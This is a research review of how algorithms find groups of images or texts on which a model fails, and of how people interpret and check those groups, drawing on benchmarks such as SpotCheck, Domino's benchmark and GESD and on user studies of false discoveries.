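Groups A and B together cover 42 of the 50 snow photos, a recall of 0.84, so the algorithm has found the snow slice. Group C covers only 24 of the 40 water photos, a recall of 0.60, so the water slice counts as missed. The discovery rate is 50%, and the false discovery rate is 25% because of group D. If both thresholds were 0.5, the discovery rate would be 100%. The water slice would also score 1.0 for precision at ten if the ten photos that best fit group C all showed dogs in water.

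Plumb and colleagues tested Spotlight, Domino, PlaneSpot and Barlow on 100 models with one to three planted slices each. Barlow fits a decision tree to image features from a network trained to resist small manipulations of its input. They then planted failures in models trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Algorithm | Discovery rate, drawn shapes | False discovery rate, drawn shapes | Discovery rate, COCO photos |
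|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The low false discovery rates don't cover every group a user would see. Each algorithm could return up to ten groups, but Plumb and colleagues counted only as many from the top of the list as they needed to calculate the discovery rate. They also excluded models on which the algorithm found no slice.

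For the COCO experiments, the researchers trained classifiers to detect animals, vehicles or furniture and again mislabeled the images in the planted slices. Some slices were broad, such as "zebras", and others narrow, such as "elephants with people". They kept the 65 of 90 models that had learned all the planted failures, meaning that recall was at least 20 points lower on each slice than outside it. They lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5 because they considered the task harder. Every algorithm still found far fewer slices than it had among the drawn shapes.

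Spotlight fell behind Domino on the photographs. Plumb and colleagues partly attribute this to Domino's use of CLIP, whose training images probably resemble COCO photos more than drawn shapes. An algorithm's ranking on one kind of image may therefore not hold for another.

The researchers could not calculate a false discovery rate for COCO because the list of these models' failures is incomplete. A group of blurry animal photos, for instance, would match neither "zebras" nor "elephants with people", but the classifier could still be weak on those photos. To complete the list, the researchers would have to check the classifier on every meaningful subset of the photos.

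### Why algorithms miss slices

Models often have more than one systematic failure. In SpotCheck, every algorithm's discovery rate fell and its false discovery rate rose as the number of planted slices increased from one to three. Discovery rates generally fell on COCO too. Plumb and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks, including Domino's, used models with a single planted failure, so they may have been too optimistic. On COCO, Domino did better than PlaneSpot when there was one broad slice, but PlaneSpot did better when there were several.

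Algorithms miss slices partly because they merge them. In the dog example, an algorithm might return all 90 failing photos as one group. Every photo would come from a true slice, but the group's precision would be only 0.56 for snow and 0.44 for water, so neither slice would count as found. On average, 57% of the images in slices that PlaneSpot missed were in merged groups like this, compared with 33% to 39% for the other algorithms.

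Plumb and colleagues looked at ten models for which PlaneSpot had merged slices especially often. In eight of them, the slices were clearly separate on PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, so the clustering step must have joined them. Merging slices may be less serious than missing them completely, since someone looking at the merged group could notice that it contains both snow and water.

Narrow slices are also harder to find. In SpotCheck, each feature added to a slice's definition roughly halves the number of images in the slice, and all the algorithms except Spotlight found fewer slices as the number of features rose. On COCO, all four algorithms did worse on narrow slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that rare slices were generally harder to identify than the other two types. The kind of feature also matters, since all four algorithms had more trouble when the slice depended on whether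 the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

An algorithm's settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Plumb and colleagues tuned each algorithm on 20 separate models whose planted slices they knew. PlaneSpot's discovery rate on these models was 0.57 when it ignored the classifier's confidence and 0.95 when it gave confidence a small weight. Domino's rate ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, depending on the weight it gave to labels and predictions. Spotlight's rate was 0.88 with either of two minimum region sizes, but the two settings differed in how well they found broad and narrow slices, so there may be no single best setting for a model that has both.

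In an ordinary audit, the auditor doesn't know the true slices, so they can't choose the settings this way. They could run an algorithm with several settings and compare the results, but they would then have more groups to check and a greater chance of a false discovery.

### What later benchmarks found

Wang and colleagues have since reported better scores on both benchmarks with InfEmbed. On a version of SpotCheck with fewer features, it had a discovery rate of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for PlaneSpot, but its false discovery rate was also higher, at 0.15 compared with 0.07. The reported uncertainty in InfEmbed's discovery rate, 0.09, is larger than the difference in discovery rates, so the improvement is doubtful. On Domino's benchmark, InfEmbed had a higher precision at ten than Domino in eight of the nine combinations of data and slice type. For rare slices in photos, it scored 0.65 and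 Domino 0.40.

In 2025, Yu and colleagues ran four algorithms on the 886 publicly available settings of Domino's benchmark. Depending on the type of slice, average precision at ten was 47% to 61% for MCSD, 36% to 53% for Domino, 29% to 43% for Spotlight and 18% to 29% for PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot came last here, although it had come first on SpotCheck. One likely reason is that it relies on the classifier's own features, which Eyuboglu and colleagues had found to work poorly on rare and mislabelled slices. In SpotCheck, the models had learned to treat the planted slices as a separate case, so their features probably distinguished them well.

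The same algorithm can get very different scores on one dataset. Zhang and colleagues list a precision at ten of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 with an ordinary network. The classifier has to tell land birds from water birds, and the known slices are land birds on water and water birds on land. The standard validation set contains many such birds. Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training data, where such birds are rare, because an auditor wouldn't normally have a dataset that balances the groups. They also chose the number of clusters by how well separated the clusters were, without using the known slices. Both choices make the test more realistic, and they probably account for much of the difference.

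In 2026, Konforti and colleagues' own method, CB-SLICE, scored between 0.78 and 1.00 on four datasets. In its matched groups, 66% to 95% of members belonged to the known slices. These figures are high, but the method had two advantages. The concepts supplied to its models included the attributes that distinguish the known slices, such as the background in Waterbirds. CB-SLICE also clustered only errors, so correctly classified images couldn't dilute its groups.

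Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, the Grounded Error Slice Dataset (GESD), from errors that were naturally occurring rather than planted. It contains more than 12,000 street scenes, faces and everyday photos. The team ran four object detectors and one model that outlines objects, and collected their false alarms and misses. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors and defined 42 slices, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Annotators spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to each slice and correcting the labels.

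On the detection slices, Zhang and colleagues' method GH-ESD had a precision at ten of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. The difference was larger for the descriptions. GH-ESD proposed 102 hypotheses, 74% of which were related to one of the experts' slices, and together they covered 90% of those slices. HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of attributes, 36% of which were related to an expert slice, and together they covered 71% of the slices. A HiBug2 user would therefore have to sort through more than 2,300 unrelated combinations, compared with about 27 unrelated hypotheses from GH-ESD.

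The same language model wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged whether each description was related to an expert slice, so its judgements may have been biased towards GH-ESD's wording. "Related" is also a loose standard. A hypothesis about hidden bicycles might count as a match for bicycles behind people even if most of the objects it picked out were behind cars. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that recall depends on the matching rule, because one method may split a slice that another keeps whole.

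GESD avoids the problem of the incomplete list by replacing every wrong prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct answer. Any other reported slice is then false by construction, so false discoveries can be counted on real photographs. However, this also removes the scattered errors that could mislead an algorithm in an ordinary test set. In practice, users would have more chance patterns to sort out, but some hypotheses outside the experts' list would be true.

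### Planted and natural failures

A common objection to these benchmarks is that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. This is a serious concern for SpotCheck because its models fail on almost every image in a planted slice. Plumb and colleagues tried milder methods on 50 other sets of drawn images. Mislabeling half of the training images in a slice produced the intended failures in 36 cases, mislabeling 30% did so in only five, and leaving the slice out of the training data never did. They chose to mislabel every training image in the slice because this worked reliably, but they acknowledge that a real dataset is unlikely to contain such a slice. A natural failure will often have a much smaller performance gap. The X-ray network, for example, still detected many collapsed lungs without a drain.

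Domino's benchmark includes milder failures, but its slices all come from attributes or subclasses already recorded in the data. Yu and colleagues criticise this because a model may also fail in ways no one has recorded. Konforti and colleagues found such a failure in a task where a model had to add two handwritten digits. Besides the two planted slices, CB-SLICE returned a group in which the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2. This group did not count towards the benchmark score because it matched neither planted slice.

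Planted failures aren't necessarily easier to find than natural ones in every respect. On COCO, the algorithms may have returned natural weaknesses instead of the planted slices, which could be one reason discovery rates were so low. Both experiments used planted failures, so the drop in discovery rates from drawn shapes to photographs doesn't measure how much harder natural failures are to find.

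The closest thing to a direct comparison of planted and natural failures comes from FACTS, a clustering algorithm that first strengthens a model's reliance on misleading cues. Zhang and colleagues report that its precision at ten was 1.00 on Waterbirds and between 0.56 and 0.62 on photos in which researchers had controlled how often objects appeared in certain settings. It scored 0.28 on the natural errors in GESD. Part of this drop comes from adapting FACTS to object detection, which required the team to mark a whole image as wrong if the model had made any error in it. In a test of one hypothesis with GH-ESD, judging whole images instead of individual objects reduced precision at ten from 0.80 to 0.60. If FACTS lost a similar amount, natural errors would still have been much harder for it than planted ones, but a single test with a different method can't establish that.

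## What people conclude from the slices they are shown

A developer can act on a group of misclassified images only after someone works out what the images have in common. Benchmarks with planted failures usually don't involve people in this step. Researchers introducing a new algorithm often described a few images from each slice themselves, but most didn't check whether the model also did badly on other images that fit the description. If the description is wrong, the developer may choose a fix that doesn't address the problem. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), the fixes participants proposed for a model's error depended heavily on what they thought had caused it, and ranged from correcting labels to collecting new data.

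### An experiment with 180 hypotheses

Johnson and colleagues trained an image model on part of COCO without planting any errors in it. They chose five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), which the model detected in 58% to 83% of the photos that contained them. For each object, they took the top four slices from each of Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that drew misclassified photos at random, for a total of 60 slices.

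The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning, and each saw 12 slices. They first looked at 40 random photos of the object and the model's average accuracy. For each slice, they then saw 20 photos with the errors outlined in red. They wrote down one group on which they thought the model underperformed and marked the photos that fitted their description. They didn't know which algorithm had produced a slice. Three participants described each slice, giving 180 hypotheses in total.

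To check a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers used CLIP to rank the giraffe photos by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted. A photo fitted this description if it showed at least one person and either the person was holding food or the giraffe had some in its mouth. The researchers labelled the photos without knowing which algorithm was involved or how often the model had been wrong. They then compared the model's accuracy on the photos they kept with its accuracy on the 100 photos that best matched the object's name alone. A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was more than 20 points.

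The researchers left out 44 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching photos for each. Of the other 136, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the baseline, and only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant. Some of the failed hypotheses may still describe mild weaknesses, since a group with a gap of 15 points would not have counted.

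The baseline of random errors did better than one might expect. Many errors probably have ordinary causes, such as small or partly hidden objects, which a person can notice in almost any 20 misclassified photos. A developer can look at random errors without an algorithm, so an algorithm should be judged by how much it improves on the baseline's 35%.

### How the check affects the result

The share of correct hypotheses depends on the comparison group. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photos that CLIP matched best to the word, but in only 58% of all broccoli photos, because CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views higher. A group of broccoli photos with an accuracy of 60% would be 28 points below the typical photos but 2 points above the whole class. Johnson and colleagues used the typical photos in their main analysis because CLIP probably also ranks clear views higher in searches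 for a description. They also tried comparing each group with the whole class.

In a third version, they ranked photos by how much better each one fitted the full description than the object's name alone. An ordinary search for "a giraffe with zebras" can return very typical giraffes and no zebras. In a trial with five descriptions, 75% of the photos retrieved with the new ranking fitted the description, compared with 48% under the ordinary ranking. However, the new ranking also selected harder photos. Even among those that fitted, the model's accuracy was 30%, compared with 47% under the ordinary ranking.

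| Search and comparison group | Baseline | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, typical photos | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Ordinary search, whole class | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| New ranking, whole class | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The three methods rank in the same order in every row, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages. Between 11% and 47% of the hypotheses based on Domino's slices were wrong, depending on the check.

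The results are also uncertain because the researchers dropped some hypotheses: about 9 of 60 for the baseline and 16 or 17 of 60 for each algorithm. If all of these were wrong, the shares in the main analysis would fall to about 52% for Domino, 36% for PlaneSpot and 30% for the baseline. With the new ranking, the researchers could check 160 of the 180 hypotheses, and Domino still came first, so the omissions probably don't explain its lead.

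The study is also small, covering one model and five kinds of object. The hypotheses aren't independent, because each participant wrote 12 and each slice prompted three. The statistical tests treat them as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than the reported standard errors of 7 to 8 points. Students recognise giraffes as well as anyone, but a radiologist might interpret a slice of X-rays quite differently from a student.

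Participants also had to write a hypothesis for every slice, even those that made little sense to them. A developer could ignore those slices and might make fewer mistakes, but only if the confusing slices were also the misleading ones.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Confusing slices were no more misleading than clear ones. On average, participants' descriptions fitted 12.9 of the 20 photos for Domino, 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for the baseline. Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices were thus about equally coherent, but they led to quite different shares of correct hypotheses. Across both algorithms' slices, the number of matching photos had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the performance gap and 0.06 with the correctness of the hypothesis. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the cases in the same order, and 0 means no such relation.) Neither correlation differed significantly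 from zero.

The study had fewer than 90 hypotheses, so it could have missed a weak relation between coherence and correctness. Even so, coherence would have been little help in deciding which slices to trust. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses about these slices.

Plumb and colleagues explain the problem with an example. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of photos of zebras with people, and an algorithm returns only the 10% it misclassifies. If there are 200 such photos, the reader sees 20 errors and none of the 180 photos that the model got right, and may well conclude that the model always fails on photos of zebras with people. If the model's accuracy on all zebra photos is 85%, it does better on this group than on zebra photos overall.

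Johnson and colleagues weren't surprised by their result, because algorithms that favour errors can leave out the successes without making a group less coherent. They advise researchers to judge algorithms by whether people reach correct hypotheses, and users to check any hypothesis on new data, however well it fits the slice.

A description can also be too broad. Plumb and colleagues re-examined an earlier finding that a classifier relied on people's hands to recognise tench, a freshwater fish. This finding suggested that the classifier would do badly whenever nobody was holding the fish. The researchers collected 40 new photos each of tench held by people, in a net and underwater. The classifier recognised all 40 held tench and 39 in a net, but only 35 underwater, so the weakness seems to concern underwater photos. The gap of about 12 points between held and underwater tench would have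 been too small to count in the experiment with students.

Researchers still use coherence as a measure of success. In 2025, Yu and colleagues proposed compactness as a better measure of a slice's coherence and as a way to evaluate algorithms. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which groups the failures of language models, asks people to spot a failure that doesn't belong in a group and to judge whether a written description is faithful to several failures from the group. Both tests are useful for finding muddled groups and bad descriptions. But people who see only failures can't tell how often the model succeeds on similar inputs, so they would approve the zebra slice.

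### Disagreement about the same slice

The three participants who saw each slice often described it differently. Across the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three agreed on 25%, only two agreed on 45%, and all three differed on 30%. For example, all three described one slice as "broccoli on pizza" but gave unrelated descriptions of another.

These figures depend on what counts as the same description. Two annotators compared the descriptions in pairs and called a pair synonymous only if both descriptions fit exactly the same images. "Children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" therefore counted as different, so some of the disagreement was only about how broad the group was. On the other hand, Johnson and colleagues counted a pair as synonymous if either annotator did. The annotators disagreed about 22 of the 120 pairs.

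The instructions may have increased the disagreement. In an early trial, participants could describe a slice freely, and they often named two groups at once, such as silhouetted giraffes and giraffes with a striped animal. The researchers then required participants to name only one group, because the algorithms' developers assume that each slice has only one. If an algorithm has merged two weaknesses into one slice, two participants may name different ones, and both may be right.

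One person's description of a slice is therefore a poor guide to what the slice contains. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could collect and discuss several descriptions of each slice. This would probably reveal more real weaknesses, but it would also give the team more hypotheses to check.

### Domino's lead over PlaneSpot

PlaneSpot found more planted failures than Domino in both drawn shapes and COCO photos, but Domino's slices led people to correct hypotheses more often. The researchers who ran the experiment had developed PlaneSpot themselves, so favouritism is unlikely to explain this result. The experiment also used COCO photos, so the kind of image can't explain it either.

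The discrepancy might be due to chance. The difference between 73% and 49% narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and Domino was significantly ahead of PlaneSpot in only one of the three versions of the check. The two kinds of study also measure different things. The share of correct hypotheses doesn't fall when an algorithm misses a slice, so an algorithm could find fewer weaknesses but show each one more clearly.

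Planted failures may also suit PlaneSpot better than natural ones, because training on wrong labels probably leaves a clear trace in the classifier's own features, while a natural weakness may not. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the classifier's features instead of CLIP's, its discovery rate on drawn shapes rose from 0.64 to 0.80. Groups based on CLIP, which learned from captions, may also match what people write down more closely.

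Finally, the check may have favoured Domino because it found matching photos with CLIP, which Domino also uses. A search for the description might return photos from the same high-error region of CLIP's space as the slice, even if the model does well on other photos that fit the description. Labelling every photo of a class by hand would avoid this problem but take much longer.

### Collecting every example that fits

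People can avoid the zebra mistake by collecting all the examples that fit a description, including those the model got right, before measuring the model's accuracy on them. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, automate this collection for text with a tool called SemSlicer. The tool turns a user's description, such as "Muslim", into a yes-or-no question, in this case whether a text is related to Muslims. It can add eight sample texts with answers, and a language model can help improve the question's wording. A smaller language model then answers the question for every text in the dataset, without seeing whether the target model was right.

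A keyword search misses too many relevant examples, though it would be simpler. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location, and searching for a longer list of related words found 65%.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices from four datasets in which the members of each slice were already labelled. They used the F1 score, which is high only if the tool collects most of the right texts and few wrong ones. The average was 63.0% with a simple question, 71.6% in the best fully automatic version and 75.9% when a researcher also helped write the question. Even with this help, scores for individual slices ranged from 96.5% for hate-speech tests about trans people to 10.9% for online comments about men. Some apparent mistakes may be faults in the labels. The team reviewed 40 comments that the tool seemed to have wrongly included in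 four slices, and judged that 24 did belong.

For a dataset of 6,000 comments, the estimated cost was $0.26 to $9.56 per slice, and human editing accounted for most of the higher figure. Crowdworkers would have cost about $432 for the same job. At $9.56 or less per slice, a developer could check every hypothesis from a study like Johnson and colleagues' instead of a sample.

The collected slices were accurate enough to reveal most weaknesses. According to the original labels, the target models did significantly worse than average on 7 of the 26 slices. The best automatic version flagged all seven, but it also wrongly flagged the hate-speech tests about gay people. The model's accuracy on the real slice was 70.6%, slightly above the average of 69.4%, but it was only 63.8% on the texts that SemSlicer collected. This is possibly because SemSlicer included tests about trans people, on which the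 model's accuracy was 53.3%.

"Significantly worse" is also a less strict criterion than the one in the experiment with students. Only one of the seven weak slices, the tests about disabled people, was more than 20 points below average.

Collecting the examples can also show users that their description doesn't express what they meant. In a case study, one researcher asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained words like "he" or "she". The researcher realised they wanted texts about imbalances of power, and a second run of the tool produced slices that fitted much better.

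### Showing people the successes

Johnson and colleagues propose that tools show users counter-examples to their hypotheses. Most tools for checking hypotheses retrieve the examples most similar to those that support the user's hypothesis, which may encourage confirmation bias. Someone who had just written "zebras with people" would see the mistake if the tool then showed dozens of such photos that the model had classified correctly. Some participants wanted to see more than 20 photos, and one wanted to search the dataset to test a description. The researchers expect counter-examples to help, but they haven't tested this.

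Some newer tools partly address this problem. *VISLIX* (2025) groups an object detector's errors, then adds nearby correct detections to each group before calculating performance on it. In the zebra example, this could add many of the 180 correctly classified photos, but only if photos that fit the same description lie close together. *PRIME* (2023) presents evidence that distance in a model's feature space can be a misleading guide to similarity of meaning. *VibE* (2025) lets users test an idea themselves by searching for a concept and comparing the results. Yuan, Miao and colleagues evaluated the tool through interviews with experts.

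Later user studies offer more evidence about how people work with such tools than about how often people's conclusions are right. In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) watched 13 data scientists explore groups in tabular data. The participants often edited a group's definition to see how much each condition contributed, which can expose a condition that makes no difference. They especially valued variables they hadn't expected to matter. In an earlier interview, an expert who had studied disparities in medical records described looking through thousands of diagnosis codes and choosing the ones already known to show disparities. An algorithm that searches all the codes would avoid this form of analyst bias.

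Some direct evidence suggests that testing a hypothesis helps. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants tried to work out what triggered a fault in an AI agent's behaviour. One group could search for clips of particular behaviour, while another used a tool that summarises an agent's behaviour. Six people in the first group revised their original hypothesis. Four of them improved their score and the other two scored the same. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to show how large the benefit is.

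*DiLLS* (2026), a paper on a tool for diagnosing failures in systems of several language-model agents, had no correct answers to score participants against, so it asked them to find evidence for the failures they reported. This should discourage pure guesswork, but it wouldn't catch a mistake like the one about zebras, because the reader has 20 photos that seem to support it.

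## Experiments with people who explore data and test models

The students in Johnson and colleagues' experiment interpreted slices that an algorithm had chosen. People who explore data on their own also choose which groups to look at, and they usually look at many more than they report. Researchers can count the resulting mistakes only if they know every true pattern in the data. The best evidence of this kind comes from experiments with ordinary tables of data rather than AI models, but an auditor who breaks down a model's errors by group does similar work.

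### False findings in free exploration

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, asked 28 students to explore invented data about either a shopping website's customers or people's sleep. Each student got a new table with 300 or 1,000 records and 10 or 12 attributes, such as age, income and hours of sleep. The researchers paired the attributes at random and made the two in each pair correlated, so they knew that any apparent relationship between attributes from different pairs was due to chance.

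The students had all taken introductory statistics and had some experience with data analysis tools. They had up to 15 minutes to draw charts, filter the data and compare groups. They were told that the data was a small but representative sample and were asked for "any reliable observations" that could help the website grow or help people sleep better.

The students reported 155 findings, and on average 62.5% of a student's findings were wrong. *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018) describes the experiment in more detail and gives averages that imply the following totals.

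| Finding | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| There is a pattern | 28 | 91 |
| There is no pattern | 35 | 1 |

Nearly all the mistakes were therefore false discoveries. The average false discovery rate was 74%. The better-known figure of "over 60%" is lower because it also includes the students' claims that there was no pattern, which were mostly correct.

The rate was high partly because the data contained few true patterns. A table with 12 attributes has 66 possible pairs, and only six of them were correlated. Someone who picked pairs at random and called them related would have been wrong about 90% of the time. The students did better, but they would probably have made fewer false claims in data with more true patterns. Auditors are often in a similar position, since most of the properties they could check have little to do with a model's errors. Even so, the 74% figure applies only to this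 experiment.

The students' accuracy had no significant correlation with their own ratings of their background in statistics, familiarity with significance tests or experience in reading charts. With 28 people, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. About a quarter of the students mentioned that they would want to check a finding with a statistical test, so some of them saw their findings as provisional.

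The researchers did run such tests. Of the patterns that passed when tested on the data the students had explored, 11% were false, compared with about 5% of those that passed on new data. There was only one case where a student was right and every statistical check was wrong. That student had noticed that slightly more women than men got a lot of sleep.

### Specific questions, penalties and visible uncertainty

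People seem to make fewer mistakes when they answer specific questions. In a 2019 experiment by Battle and Heer, participants used the charting program Tableau to answer questions such as which of four parts of an aircraft appeared to get damaged the most. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) gives the share of wrong answers as about 20% in one passage and at most 25% in another.

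The tasks probably explain part of the difference. Anyone who reads the aircraft chart correctly should get the right answer, because the question is about the records in the chart. Zgraggen's students could read every chart correctly and still be wrong, because they were drawing conclusions about a population from a small sample. Pu and Kay, in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, make a similar distinction between finding something in a dataset, such as a suitable house, and generalising from it.

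Battle and Heer suggest that their participants also had more experience with data, and that people are more careful when they choose from a few possible answers. Sarma and colleagues add that Zgraggen's students faced no penalty for false findings, so they may have thought that more findings were better. Johnson and colleagues' students, who had to write a hypothesis for every slice, were under even more pressure to report something. The two data exploration experiments differed in all these respects, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

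Sarma and colleagues ran their own experiment with penalties for mistakes. They asked 180 people online to play a manager who decides which sales regions make a profit on average. Each region had 200 stores, but participants saw the profits of only 20 of them. In each of 30 rounds, they judged 12, 16 or 20 regions, and their points determined a bonus of up to $4.50. About 70% of the regions were not profitable.

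| Decision | Region is profitable | Region is not profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as profitable | +50 | −150 |
| Mark as not profitable | −40 | +10 |

If *p* is the chance that a region is profitable, marking it as profitable is the better choice only when

50*p* − 150(1 − *p*) > −40*p* + 10(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 0.64. A participant who never marked a region as profitable would lose an average of 5 points per region, so refusing to commit wasn't a good strategy either.

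Each participant saw one of three kinds of chart. The first showed each store's profit as a dot. The second showed the average with a 50% confidence interval, a bar indicating how uncertain the average was. The third showed this uncertainty as a curve that was highest over the most plausible values.

The researchers compared the participants with two automatic strategies. One tested each region at the 25% significance level without correcting for the number of regions. The other applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that limits the false discovery rate.

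| Chart or strategy | Regions wrongly marked as profitable | Participants with a positive average score |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | about 25% | 0% |
| Average with interval | 14–15% | 23% |
| Curve | 10–13% | 32% |
| Test without correction | 19–22% | – |
| Test with correction | 1–4% | – |

Showing the uncertainty considerably lowered the false discovery rate, to 39% with intervals and 34% with curves, compared with about 45% for the uncorrected test and even more with dots. Even with intervals or curves, the rate was still above the 25% that Sarma and colleagues had designed the points to encourage. But participants who saw intervals or curves also missed more of the profitable regions.

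General caution seems to explain these participants' behavior better than a correction for the number of comparisons, which Sarma and colleagues conclude they were probably making, though imperfectly. A proper correction becomes stricter as the number of comparisons grows, but participants were no stricter with 20 regions than with 12. With curves, the share of regions they wrongly marked as profitable rose slightly, from 10.4% to 13.2%. Only two of the 180 described a strategy that took account of the number of charts or resembled a formal correction. One of them mentally made the bars 50% longer before deciding.

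More often, participants who changed their strategy became cautious after losing points. Auditors rarely get such quick feedback, and might not find out for months that a reported failure wasn't real. Nine participants described guessing at random or taking wild risks, some after losing many points, so large penalties can also backfire. All participants had the same penalties, so the experiment can't show how much the penalties improved their decisions.

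The charts also affected how people decided. Of the 60 participants who saw dots, 39 counted how many dots lay above or below zero, which ignores the size of the profits and losses unless they gave extra weight to extreme values. Of the 60 who saw curves, 28 looked at how much of the curve lay below zero, which is close to the right calculation. Eight of those who saw intervals checked whether the bar crossed zero, which for a 50% interval amounts to the uncorrected test.

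Tools for examining AI models could show uncertainty in the same way. A chatbot with an overall error rate of 12% might fail on 3 of 10 prompts in one slice (30%) and 20 of 50 in another (40%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 65% for the first slice and 26% to 55% for the second. Only the first interval includes 12%, so an auditor who sees the intervals is less likely to take the smaller slice for an established weakness.

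### How expectations shape a search

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, or to accept such evidence too easily. An auditor who suspects that a chatbot ignores prohibitions might write dozens of prompts containing prohibitions and collect the failures, but never try the same prompts with the prohibitions removed. Pu and Kay argue that this bias leads analysts to explore only part of the data and draw conclusions that don't hold elsewhere.

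There is some evidence that people who build models are prone to confirmation bias. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a survey in which many data scientists placed too much trust in tools that explain a model's predictions. The review also warns that developers more readily accept an explanation that matches their expectations. This suggests that confirmation bias could affect an audit, but it doesn't show how many false failures the bias would add.

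Anchoring means giving too much weight to a first guess. One of Zgraggen's students wrongly concluded that people who fall asleep faster sleep better, and so spent the rest of the session looking for what affects the time it takes to fall asleep. This single case doesn't show how strong anchoring usually is.

The statisticians Gelman and Loken describe a less obvious problem as a "garden of forking paths". An analyst makes many choices after seeing the data, and would have made different ones if the data had looked different. Suppose an auditor notices that a chatbot often fails on long prompts and has to decide what counts as long. The gap in failure rate between long and short prompts is small with a cut-off of 100 words but large with a cut-off of 200, so 200 seems the natural choice. The auditor then runs a single significance test, which doesn't account for the other cut-offs. An honest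 auditor can do this, and may not even remember considering the alternatives.

Zgraggen and colleagues counted the comparisons that students made but did not report. They recorded each student's screen, voice and eye movements, then watched the recording with the student and asked what they had been looking for at each step. They found 620 unreported comparisons, about 22 per student and four for each of the 155 reported findings. Someone who read only the reports could not tell how many other patterns the students had considered.

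Hullman and Heer, whose criticism Pu and Kay summarise, object to treating every comparison as a test. Analysts may look at a chart just to get to know the data, and they may have good prior reasons to take one pattern more seriously than another. This is a fair objection to the exact count of 620, but it doesn't make the reported findings more reliable, because the students chose them from a much larger number of patterns they had looked at.

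Studies of people examining AI models have mostly described how these people work, not how often they are wrong. *What Did My AI Learn?* (2022), by Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, is about how data scientists make sense of a model's behaviour. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), by Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, summarises that paper's account as four phases. Someone notices an unexpected output (surprise), groups it with similar cases (schemas), proposes an explanation (hypotheses) and checks it (assessment). *fAIlureNotes* (2023) describes Affinity, a tool that supports this kind of work by letting engineers group images and write down why they think the model failed on each group.

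Expectations can influence each of these phases. Two auditors with different expectations may start from different cases, because different outputs surprise them. Expectations can also affect which cases auditors group together, since they can widen or narrow a group after seeing where the errors are. Auditors can correct such mistakes in the assessment phase, but only if they also look for cases in which the model succeeds.

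People who diagnose language models seem to look for more than one kind of evidence. Beekman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, observed eight practitioners using a prototype toolkit. They all began with a basic evaluation of the model. They then compared several examples, performance measures and outputs from tools that analyse the model's internal workings. These habits should reduce the influence of a first impression. However, the practitioners often struggled to interpret the output of the analysis tools or know how to act on it.

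### Failure reports from the public

A team can broaden its search by asking many people what went wrong. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) tested this with a model that detects whether a person in a photo is wearing glasses. The model was more than 99% accurate overall. They showed online workers photos that it had misclassified and asked why it might have failed. A typical answer was that the glasses had no rims and reflected the light. Each worker earned $1 for describing three photos, so the 163 reports cost about $55 in pay.

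The researchers then built Deblinder, a program that helps developers find patterns in such reports. It extracts common phrases and places those with similar meanings close together, so "frames" appears near "rims" and "hat" near "helmet". Frequent phrases appear larger. A developer can collect reports that support a hypothesis, then test it by running the model on new photos or by editing a photo, for example to darken clear frames.

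Ten practitioners, most of them doctoral students, used Deblinder to form two or three hypotheses each. Eight got their ideas from the map of phrases, while two looked for errors they already had in mind. After the researchers merged similar hypotheses, eight remained.

| Hypothesis | Participants |
|---|---|
| Thin, clear or no rims | 7 |
| Dark or tinted lenses | 5 |
| Eyes covered | 4 |
| Poor image quality | 2 |
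| Looking sideways | 2 |
| Eyebrows mistaken for frames | 1 |
| Shadow over the eyes | 1 |
| Glasses in an unusual position | 1 |

The three most common hypotheses account for 16 of the 23 mentions. This is more agreement than one might expect from the earlier experiment, in which people often described the same slice differently. But all ten participants saw the same reports on a map that emphasised frequent phrases, so they may have agreed because it drew their attention to the same words. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a hypothesis is true.

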